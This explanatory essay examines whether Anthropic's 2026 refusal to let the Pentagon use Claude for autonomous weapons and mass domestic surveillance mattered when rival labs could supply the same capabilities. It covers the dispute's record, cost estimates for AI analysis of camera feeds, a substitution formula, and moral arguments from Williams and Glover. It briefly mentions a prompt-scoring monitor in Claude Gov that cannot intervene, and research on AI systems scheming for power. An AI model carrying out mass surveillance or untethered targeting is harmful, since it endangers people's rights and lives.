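# Whether one AI lab's limits on military and surveillance use matter when other labs supply the same capabilities

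## The two refused uses and the 2026 dispute over them

Anthropic is an American company that trains the AI model Claude. In February 2026 it refused to let the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the present administration calls the Department of War) use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a danger to its supply chain. It also signed new agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Like Anthropic, these are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

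### Fully autonomous weapons

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human approving each attack. The Pentagon's directive similarly defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This definition includes weapons whose operator watches and can call off an attack, provided the weapon needs no further input to carry one out, as DefenseScoop (2023) reported when officials last revised the directive. Anthropic's wording may be narrower. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive described weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely", which could exclude the supervised kind.

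Such weapons predate the dispute. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* counts it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The same article describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can fly a whole mission alone, although an operator reportedly still makes the final decision on each target. The Altius is semi-autonomous only because of how it is used, which the military could change.

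American policy does not forbid that choice. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), lists the requirement for a "human in the loop" among the myths about the directive. The directive does require three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though some supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships are exempt. One of the three who approve development is the under secretary for research and engineering. Emil Michael, who held that post in early 2026, was also the official negotiating with Anthropic.

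The software aboard a drone mostly recognises objects and steers. A language model like Claude could instead merge sensor data, drone footage, intercepted messages and reports from units on the ground into one picture, propose and rank targets, and draft the order to strike. This is decision support as long as a person approves each strike, but without that approval the same model becomes part of a fully autonomous weapon. It is uncertain where the directive would place such a system, since it covers weapons and exempts "systems that are not weapon systems". Just Security also finds it unclear how the Pentagon would classify AI agents that plan and carry out military actions in several steps. A language model can also have a more limited role. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reports that in a Pentagon contest for drone software, OpenAI offered only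 to translate voice commands into digital instructions, with no part in selecting targets.

### Mass domestic surveillance

Mass domestic surveillance means collecting or analysing data on a country's own residents in bulk, without individual suspicion. For AI, the analysis matters more because much of the collecting has already happened. In a 2026 court filing, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) pointed to the breadth of the data that the Pentagon and other agencies collect. According to Amodei, the government can also buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant.

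Each of these records reveals little by itself. A location trail shows that some phone is at one address at night and at another on Sundays. To learn about the person carrying it, somebody has to match the phone to a name, find that name in other files, read what the person has written and work out what it all means. An analyst who gave one hour to each of a million people would need about 500 working years. A language model can do the matching and reading for everyone in the file, then answer questions in plain English, such as who attended a certain protest and who their friends are. David Bader, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told The Hill (2026) that profiling millions of Americans used to be computationally impractical and is now trivial. For written material, the main limit was probably the number of people available to read it, not computing power,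 but he is right either way that a practical obstacle that once protected people is gone, and that the law was written while it still existed.

### How the Pentagon buys language models

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The contracts were not public until a lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of them, many heavily redacted. They set out a much closer relationship than an ordinary software sale. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the labs agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", advise on the Pentagon's AI strategy, join its simulated exercises and forecast the risks of their own future models. The Pentagon in turn could brief the labs on its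 missions and on threats.

A lab's model often reaches the military through an integrator, a contractor such as Palantir that builds the model into a larger system. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, the versions of Claude made for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

It also matters which network a model runs on. In February 2026, Axios reported, Claude was the only one of these models available on the military's classified systems, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok ran on unclassified ones with their ordinary safeguards lifted. One of the outlet's sources thought contract limits hardly mattered on the unclassified systems, where people mostly want help with slides. The military plans real operations on the classified systems. The Pentagon's newer platform, GenAI.mil, is meant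 to give all three million of its civilian and military staff access to several companies' models. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* dates the platform's launch to December 2025.

The model comes with a usage policy, the vendor's list of permitted and forbidden uses, which binds the customer by contract. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work had always ruled out the two uses at issue. Brianna Rosen of Oxford University notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the Trump administration accepted the restrictions when it awarded the July 2025 contract. The Pentagon's security agency also cleared Anthropic for top secret work while the restrictions were in force, after vetting the company for 18 months.

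### From the January memorandum to the designation

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest record of what came next, and it sets out the facts that neither side disputes. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil. Officials told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up all but two of the restrictions.

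On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, turned that demand into policy for every supplier. His strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026) calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. The memorandum also includes projects to put GenAI.mil on networks "at all classification levels" and to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

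By then, Amodei and Michael had been emailing since early December. A court later released the messages, and *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (AJ Dellinger, 2026) quotes from them. Michael called Amodei's proposed guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". He also rejected any distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Amodei objected to the clause because American law allows some domestic surveillance, so a promise to stay within the law would still permit surveillance he wanted to rule out. On February 15 he was still hopeful enough to blame misunderstanding, writing that some of Anthropic's intent had perhaps got lost "in the back and forth on legal language". *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces part of that message.

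Two episodes strengthened the Pentagon's view that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. Michael later declared in court that in December Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time for any exception to a limit. Then US forces used Claude in the raid on Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, and the Pentagon claimed that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns afterwards, which Anthropic denied. Both sides were also talking to the press, and Michael came to see Anthropic's publicity as evidence of hostility.

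Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the California court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. He then said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from specified government contracts. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. He also pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since the first implies Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

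At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal letter, which Anthropic received on March 4, was much narrower. It relied on a statute that Congress wrote to stop adversaries from sabotaging sensitive military systems, and it barred Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers the next day that the great majority of them were unaffected and that the company would sue. Negotiations had continued even after the designation was signed. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei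 new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The courts have since split. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally, while an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

### What Anthropic permitted, and its two reasons

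Anthropic accepted military work. Its policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and Amodei listed operational planning among Claude's existing uses. The Intercept, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes US Central Command using Claude for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran. Neither limit rules out that use if people approve the strikes. Rosen observes that Anthropic's terms never prohibited the mass surveillance of foreign nationals.

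The company gave different reasons for its two limits. It refused weapons use mainly because, Amodei wrote, today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough", and the oversight that such weapons would need does not exist. He thought the weapons might prove critical to national defence and did not call them wrong in principle. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, though he said officials had not accepted. One person close to the labs' talks with the Pentagon told Axios that the companies do not fully understand how their models will respond in certain scenarios, and asked whether even a one-in-a-million chance of something unpredictable is too much when the result could be a catastrophe.

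Anthropic objected to mass domestic surveillance on grounds of rights. Amodei argued that it is incompatible with democratic values, and that where it is legal, this is only because legislators have not caught up with what AI can do. In the negotiations Anthropic also raised a technical worry, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, so this objection overlaps a little with the one about reliability in weapons. A more reliable model weakens the case against using it in weapons, and a rival lab that trusts its own model more can already say that the objection does not apply to it. A more capable model, however, makes the surveillance problem worse. Only a change in the law would answer the surveillance objection, and until then a clause permitting "all lawful uses" permits much of what Anthropic was trying to prevent.

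Hegseth was serious about turning to other vendors. OpenAI reportedly completed its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day of the deadline. When substitution, the replacement of a refusing supplier with a willing one, is quick and complete, the refusing company may lose a contract and nothing else may change. The first question is therefore the refusal's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens after it and what would have happened without it. Are fewer Americans subject to bulk surveillance, or do fewer weapons fire without a human decision, than if Anthropic had signed? If one company's refusal cannot achieve that, what would make the same limit hold for every supplier?

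## The case that one lab's refusal changes little

One answer is that almost nothing would be different, because the Pentagon buys from someone else and the surveillance or the weapon goes ahead anyway. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Several labs have models that can do the refused work about equally well.
2. At least one of those labs will sell its model for that work.
3. The buyer can switch to the willing lab quickly and cheaply.
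4. So the work goes ahead almost as it would have without the refusal.

Hegseth made a version of this argument to Amodei at a meeting on February 24. He said that his other vendors had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns and "would never hold any veto power over" the Pentagon. This account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who attended the meeting. The government does not dispute it, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California adopted it.

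The Pentagon had real alternatives to Anthropic, though as a negotiator it had reason to exaggerate them. OpenAI, Google and xAI were already supplying the unclassified systems, and an official claimed that one of the three had accepted "all lawful purposes" and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic* reported that xAI had agreed to such a clause and that Emil Michael said OpenAI and Google had agreed in principle. Neither OpenAI nor Google had signed, and OpenAI was reportedly "not close" on Monday, February 23, but it had a deal by that Friday. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) considered this part of the story ordinary commerce, since vendors often restrict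 how customers use a technology, and a customer who dislikes one contract can look for another.

The second premise is easy to satisfy because it takes only one seller. If three rivals decide independently and each has a 63% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 95%. Real labs watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, but the Pentagon had a seller once xAI accepted the clause. It was still uncertain whether xAI's model was good enough.

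The first and third premises were weaker in February 2026. Claude was still the only model of its kind on the classified systems, and an official said talks with Anthropic were continuing because "we need them and we need them now", according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down*. Defense One (2026) expected a designation to start a "lengthy and likely expensive" process. Over a few years, though, the market has moved in the Pentagon's favour. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, measured concentration among companies that sell access to language models by adding up the squares of their market shares. This index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, roughly equivalent to going from two equal firms to five. Those figures cover commercial sales, and far fewer companies can supply a classified network.

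### What it would cost to watch every camera

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports Anthropic's refusal but argues in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026) that "individual acts of corporate courage will not solve the problem". He calls the refusal "valuable and commendable" because it helps to set a norm, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists him as a signatory of a brief supporting the company. However, he expects mass surveillance to become so cheap, and the models for it so common, that the government will soon not need any particular company's consent.

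Patel's example is the roughly 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States. Suppose a model processes one frame from each camera every ten seconds, or about 3.15 million frames per camera per year. Each frame takes up about 1,000 tokens, the units by which vendors charge for a model's input and output, so each camera uses 3.15 billion tokens a year. At ten cents per million tokens, that costs $315 per camera, or $31.5 billion a year for all 100 million, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

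Ten cents per million input tokens is a fair price for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OpenRouter's *Qwen3.5-9B* (2026) lists that model, which can read images, at $0.04. Doubleword's price for Google's larger open model, Gemma 4 26B, works out at $0.08. These prices would bring the annual bill to about $13 billion and $25 billion. Google's closed models cost more. Google charges $0.30 for image input to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which it describes as its most cost-efficient model, and at that rate analysing the camera footage would cost $95 billion. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, puts the cost of analysing an hour of video with a model like Gemini at roughly ten cents, compared with the 3.6 cents implied by Patel's assumptions. Stanley's figure would put the total at $88 billion.

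Patel counts only the cost of having the model read the footage. Having it also write a 50-token note on each frame, a sentence or two, would add about $2.4 billion at the price of Qwen3.5-9B and $39 billion at the price of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. He also leaves out the cost of getting the footage. Many of these cameras belong to shops and households, and somebody would have to obtain each feed, legally or otherwise, and send it to a data centre. So $30 billion is a reasonable estimate of one part of the cost, and the total would be higher.

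His forecast of how fast that cost will fall is much less secure. Patel assumes that a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper every year, so the $30 billion falls to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. Others had used this figure before him, including the venture capital firm a16z in *LLMflation*. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall at very roughly five to ten times a year.

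*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on standard tests between April 2024 and late 2025, and found a similar range for the best models. But the rate varied widely with the score. On a test of advanced science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. Describing what a camera shows is an undemanding task, so the slower rate is probably the better guide, although a science test is a poor measure of how well a model interprets images. Du's figures for the cheapest class of models also suggest a slow decline. Their list prices halved about every 1.1 years, or fell 1.9-fold a year, though the data are scattered and not adjusted for improvements in the models. The price of Google's cheapest line even rose between versions, from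 the $0.25 that Google lists for the older Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

By 2030 the choice of rate makes a thousandfold difference to Patel's total:

| Year | Tenfold fall each year | Fivefold fall each year | 1.7-fold fall each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion |
| 2027 | $3.2 billion | $6.3 billion | $18.6 billion |
| 2028 | $315 million | $1.3 billion | $10.9 billion |
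| 2029 | $32 million | $252 million | $6.4 billion |
| 2030 | $3 million | $50 million | $3.8 billion |

The slow column weakens his argument less than it might seem to, because a government doesn't need to watch every camera. It could start with a million cameras in the places that interest it, for $315 million a year at today's price. Surveillance on that scale is already affordable and does not require a frontier model.

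### When open-weight models catch up

If no lab will sell, Patel expects the government to fall back on open-weight models. He guesses that the best models of early 2027 will be able to support mass surveillance, once someone has removed their safeguards, and that open models will match them by late 2027 or 2028. Officials could then accept the labs' limits and use an open model instead, because it would be "definitely smart enough to note-take a camera feed". Patel says the result would be the same even if the three leading labs all refused and were willing to be destroyed for it.

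The evidence on timing mostly supports him. Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, and Gundlach and colleagues put the lag of open models in general at a few months. Open models can already take notes on a camera feed. *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open weights MoE performers* reports that Qwen3.5's open versions accept images and video, have excellent vision, and are free to use under their licence.

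Patel exaggerates when he writes that within 12 months "everyone and their mother" will be able to train models as good as today's best. Training remains expensive. By Du's figures, even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model known for being cheap, cost $5.4 million to train, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $340 million. The argument still holds, because the government only has to download a model that someone else has trained. Whether the law could control such downloads is a separate question.

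More seriously, the camera example leaves out the harder part of surveillance, matching the notes to names and other files, which takes long chains of reasoning over messy records. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. The gap between open models and the frontier may therefore be wider in real investigations than on tests. Patel's dates are a forecast for such work, and a lab's refusal could still matter in the meantime.

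Even so, the lag between open models and the frontier protects people only while open models are too weak for the job. Open models will always be some months behind, which matters to a general who wants the best model available, but surveillance needs only a model that is good enough. Once an open model reaches that level, the refusing labs have no leverage over the buyer, however much frontier models improve.

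### How much use a refusal avoids

A simple formula shows how the premises combine. Take a period of *T* months in which the buyer would have used the refusing lab's model for the disputed purpose. Let *s* be the probability that another lab supplies a substitute, *D* the delay in months before the substitute is working, and *r* its capability relative to the model it replaces. If *r* is 0.9, a month with the substitute counts as nine tenths of a month of the original use. The expected use avoided, in months, is then:

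**(1 − *s*)*T* + *s*[*D* + (1 − *r*)(*T* − *D*)]**

The first part covers the possibility that nobody else supplies the capability, in which case the refusal prevents all *T* months of use. The second part covers the more likely outcome, in which someone else does. The refusal then prevents all use during the delay, and afterwards only the use lost because the substitute is less capable. The expression simplifies to *T* − *sr*(*T* − *D*), where the subtracted term is the use that happens anyway.

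The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from measurements. Over three years, with a 95% chance of substitution:

| Delay (*D*) | Relative capability (*r*) | Use avoided | Share of 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.9 | 10.4 months | 29% |
| 1 month | 1.0 | 2.8 months | 8% |
| 1 month | 1.2 | −3.9 months | −11% |

In the first case, the delay accounts for 5.7 months, more than half of the total. The weaker substitute adds 2.9 months, and the small chance that nobody supplies adds 1.8. In the second case, that small chance accounts for most of the total. The refusal avoids 29% of the use in the first case, which is hard to dismiss, and 8% in the second, which is close to what the substitution argument implies. The difference comes entirely from how long the buyer waits and how good the replacement is.

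The third case is negative because the substitute is better than the model it replaced, so the buyer does more of what the lab refused to do. With a delay of one month, a substitute that is 8% better is enough to cancel the benefit. A buyer with a better option would normally have taken it already, but the refusal could make the buyer look harder, or lead it to invest in a rival that it would otherwise have neglected.

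The substitution argument has three empirical premises, each corresponding to a term in the formula: comparable models (*r*), a willing seller (*s*) and easy switching (*D*). The values of these terms differ between the two refused uses. A weapon needs integration and testing before anyone can field it, which probably makes *D* longer than for software that searches records. The values also change over time. Suppose every frontier lab refused, making *s* zero, but a good enough open model appeared after 12 months. The formula as it stands would give 36 months as the effect of the labs' refusal, when the correct figure would be at most 12.

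The formula also assumes that the buyer would have gone ahead. The Pentagon said the limit was unnecessary because mass surveillance is already illegal. If officials had no plans for mass surveillance, the refusal prevented nothing, and if there was an even chance that they would start, every figure in the table should be halved. Treating capability as a sliding scale is another simplification, because a model that is 90% as good may do the whole job or be useless for it.

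The formula also omits what refusing costs the lab. In court, Anthropic presented evidence of possible contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Clearinghouse. The formula also leaves out the effect on other labs, legislators and the public, which people who defend the refusal rely on heavily. Finally, someone may think it wrong to take part in mass surveillance no matter who else would do it. That objection does not depend on the refusal having any effect, so the value of *s* is irrelevant to it.

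### Whether refusing could do harm

Counting months of use treats all suppliers as equally safe. If the work passes to a less careful lab, each month of it could do more damage than before, and the lab that refused is no longer there to object. The formula can account for this by multiplying the substitute's use by *k*, the harm it causes per unit of use compared with the original. Harm avoided is then *T* − *ksr*(*T* − *D*). With a six-month delay and a substitute 90% as capable, the refusal backfires once *k* exceeds 1.4. With a one-month delay and an equal substitute, the threshold is 1.08, so when a lab is easier to replace, a smaller difference in care is enough to make its refusal backfire.

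In an internal memo of February 27, later published by The Information, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's new agreement as "safety theater". If he was right, the work had gone to a supplier with weaker protections. But OpenAI had just taken his customer, so he was not a neutral judge.

However, this argument works only if the careful lab would have made a difference by staying. To do so, it would need to see how the military uses its model, be able to change what the model does, or have officials who listen to it. The California court's undisputed facts largely rule out the first two. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery. A monitor in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test each new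 model before approving it, and Anthropic only responds to their feedback.

A lab does control training, so it decides how a model behaves before handing it over, and each new version completely replaces the last. This gives the lab real influence over weapons, where a carefully trained model might misidentify fewer targets. It helps much less with surveillance. Careful training would spare some people the serious harm of being wrongly flagged, but it would also make the system better at finding the people it was built to find.

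A supplier can make officials listen by threatening to leave, but the threat only works if the supplier is hard to replace, and people who make the substitution argument believe it is easy to replace. If they also argue that staying preserves influence, they must explain how that influence comes from something other than bargaining power, such as expertise or trust.

Trust did not help Anthropic much. In the four-page memorandum justifying the designation, Michael gave as one of his grounds that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. He was referring to a comment one executive made to a software vendor. Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it. If a single question counted as evidence of hostility, a company that stayed and kept asking questions would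 probably not have changed much.

Refusing also didn't end Anthropic's dealings with the government. On April 17, seven weeks after the president ordered every agency to stop using its products, Amodei was at the White House discussing how the government might work with the company on its new model, Mythos. According to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was already deploying it.

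## The case that a refusal matters even when others supply

The events of 2026 provide some evidence about whether a refusal changes what the public, rival labs and Congress do. That evidence, such as figures for app downloads, cannot settle the moral question of whether it is wrong to take part in surveillance that would happen anyway.

Anthropic does not seem to have been counting on delay. In its February 26 statement, it promised that if the Pentagon dropped the company, it would "work to enable a smooth transition to another provider" and keep its models available in the meantime. The promise concerned the military work that Anthropic accepted, but a rival's model that can do that work can probably serve the refused uses too. If Anthropic had wanted to hold up surveillance for as long as possible, it would not have offered to help a rival take over.

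### Publicity, rival staff and customers

A public refusal can reveal what the government asked for, which outsiders never learn when a vendor quietly signs or leaves. If refusals have this effect, documents that would otherwise have stayed private should come out, and opinion should then shift.

Hegseth's January memorandum had already stated the general demand, but the emails between Amodei and Michael, the Pentagon's grounds for the designation and the account of the February 24 meeting became public because Anthropic sued. The causal link to the refusal is unusually clear, since without it there would have been no designation and no lawsuit. However, the disclosures also depended on the Pentagon's decision to make the designation. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official whom the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic and the Department of War*, thought the Pentagon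 should simply cancel the contract and find another lab. Had Hegseth done that, far less would have become public. A customer may respond more calmly to the next lab that refuses.

There is less evidence that public opinion shifted. Rob Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports Anthropic, cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of AI as to say the military should be able to use the tools however it wants. A single poll measures opinion at only one moment, and Americans may well have thought the same in January.

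A refusal can also help employees of other labs press their own managers for limits. If managers say that such limits are impossible, engineers can point to a company that kept them. Some senior people at other labs spoke up before the deadline. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that the last thing he wanted was government use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, agreed, adding that such surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. They probably already held these views. Ball reported that the researchers he spoke to at other frontier labs had principles similar to Anthropic's and often stricter. The refusal gave such people an occasion to speak and perhaps made it safer to do so.

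OpenAI signed that Friday anyway, though staff pressure may have affected its terms. According to Wiblin, OpenAI and Microsoft later supported Anthropic's challenge to the designation. A company can do that because it fears the same punishment, even if it doesn't want the same limits. That fear may also have made other labs less willing to set limits, since their managers had seen Anthropic punished for refusing. Zvi quotes a report that the Pentagon hoped its negotiations with Anthropic would force OpenAI, Google and xAI to accept "all lawful use" as well.

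Customers' reaction is much better measured. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose 295% on Saturday, February 28, to about four times Friday's number, as Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) gives 9% as the typical daily change over the previous 30 days, presumably up or down, since a 9% rise every day would multiply uninstalls thirteenfold in a month. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store grew by 775%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Claude became the most popular iPhone app that Saturday and the most popular on all US phones by Monday.

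Users clearly reacted to something that weekend, but three pieces of news had arrived within about two days: Amodei's refusal, the government's retaliation and OpenAI's deal. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) ties the boycott to OpenAI's deal. Some users may have objected to any deal with this Pentagon, and would have left OpenAI even if Anthropic had never had a contract. The refusal probably contributed, because it made OpenAI's deal look like a choice and gave angry users another app to move to, but we can't tell from the figures how much.

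They also come without a baseline. If few people were uninstalling the app to begin with, quadrupling that number may leave nearly all of its users in place, and a rival's managers will care most about whether the loss lasts. A $200 million contract equals a year's revenue from about 830,000 subscribers paying $20 a month, and many of the people who deleted ChatGPT presumably used it for free. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's own business unclear.

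A refusal could also influence Congress, though more slowly. Amodei's complaint that the law has not caught up with AI is in effect addressed to legislators, and a company that gives up a contract over that gap gives them a concrete case to argue about. If this persuaded them, members would cite the dispute, and stalled bills would gain new sponsors. But Anthropic noted in its statement that government purchases of Americans' data had already drawn opposition from both parties. A bill on the subject after February 2026 is therefore weak evidence of the refusal's influence unless its sponsors say the dispute prompted them.

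### Whether it makes Anthropic's other promises credible

Labs make many promises that outsiders cannot check, and a company that keeps one even when doing so seriously hurts it gives people a reason to believe the rest. Scott Alexander makes a version of this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. Anthropic had recently published work that played down the danger of AI systems scheming for power and emphasized other risks, including human misuse. Alexander thought this could be an honest opinion or an excuse to drop awkward safety work. When the company then stood up to the Pentagon over human misuse, he took the opinion to be honest, and so thought Anthropic might change its mind if more evidence of power-seeking appeared.

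A lab's refusal is stronger evidence that its promises are sincere if an insincere lab would have been unlikely to refuse. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the lab is sincere, and that a sincere lab would refuse in this situation 80% of the time. The refusal raises the 50% to 80% if an insincere lab would refuse 20% of the time, but only to 57% if an insincere lab would refuse 60% of the time.

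Zvi admires the refusal but gives reasons to take the second possibility seriously. He argued that Anthropic could not give in, because its reputation for responsibility had attracted staff and business customers, and it might lose "a very large fraction of its employees" if it reversed its position. The Pentagon contract was worth less than 1% of its revenue. Given those facts, even a cynical company might have refused. The threatened designation is evidence of sincerity, since it put far more money at risk than the contract did. Anthropic knew of that threat when it refused and could not have known that Claude would top the download charts two days later. Because the next lab to refuse will have seen that happen, its refusal will be weaker evidence of sincerity.

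The prediction about employees is also the main argument that refusing helps a lab recruit. It is a sympathetic commentator's forecast of what would have happened if Anthropic had given in, which it did not. Hiring and resignation figures at Anthropic and its rivals from before and after February would be a better test, though pay and the quality of each company's models would also affect them.

### Taking part in a wrong that happens anyway

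Suppose Anthropic refused and the surveillance went ahead exactly as it would have with Anthropic's help. Would it still have been wrong to help?

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a similar case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George declines, the post will go to a man with no scruples who will push the research faster. This is the substitution argument with an AI lab in George's place and xAI in the other man's, including the warning that refusing could do harm.

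Utilitarians, who judge an act by the total good or harm that results, must tell George to take the job. Williams objected that they also find this answer obvious, because their theory makes a person as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. The theory leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". If that idea is right, each lab is responsible for the surveillance its own models carry out, and Anthropic cannot excuse what Claude does by pointing to what OpenAI's models do.

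This argument gives George a reason to refuse but does not prove that he must. Williams doubted that any kind of act is wrong regardless of its consequences. The argument is also harder to apply to a company, because George's integrity depends on how his work fits with what he cares about, and a corporation does not care about things in the way a person does. The engineers who would have to adapt Claude for the work do care in that way, so the argument applies best to them, and to the company only to the extent that it acts for them.

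Williams would not have given the download figures much weight either. He remarked that people who appeal to remote effects are usually not very certain of them, and that they accept flimsy ones when these support the respectable moral answer.

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, replied on behalf of people who judge actions by their consequences in "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (1975; Polish translation, Glover, 2003). His example is also a scientist who takes up weapons research because somebody else would do it anyway. Glover thinks this excuse usually fails because the scientist has considered only the effect on weapons. If he refused, he could do useful research instead, and he might slightly lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues. The next candidate, if turned away, would only have complained about the job market. The scientist who refuses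 can also campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. A lab that sold bulk surveillance would likewise look hypocritical if it asked Congress to ban it.

Glover admits that these side effects can be too small to matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may do more good by taking the job, whereas a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have a great effect. Anthropic's position in February 2026 was much closer to Russell's. A small company that sells camera software to a police department is closer to the obscure scientist, and its refusal might achieve nothing.

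Glover also considers contributions that seem too small to count. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, and they all believe they have harmed nobody because no villager could notice the loss of one bean. The villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm. By the same reasoning, if several labs' models each read part of a surveillance file, no lab can excuse its part as trivial. This does not settle George's case, because there someone else is ready to take his place.

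Glover discusses one argument for refusing even when others will do the work. He calls it the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's line that the lie may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through me. He accepts that people who live by it are often admirable but denies that this makes their choices right, because their refusal may leave others worse off. Anthropic's refusal could do so if a careless rival took over the surveillance and flagged more innocent people. The objection has force only if Anthropic could have protected those people by staying, which is doubtful for a company that cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model after delivery.

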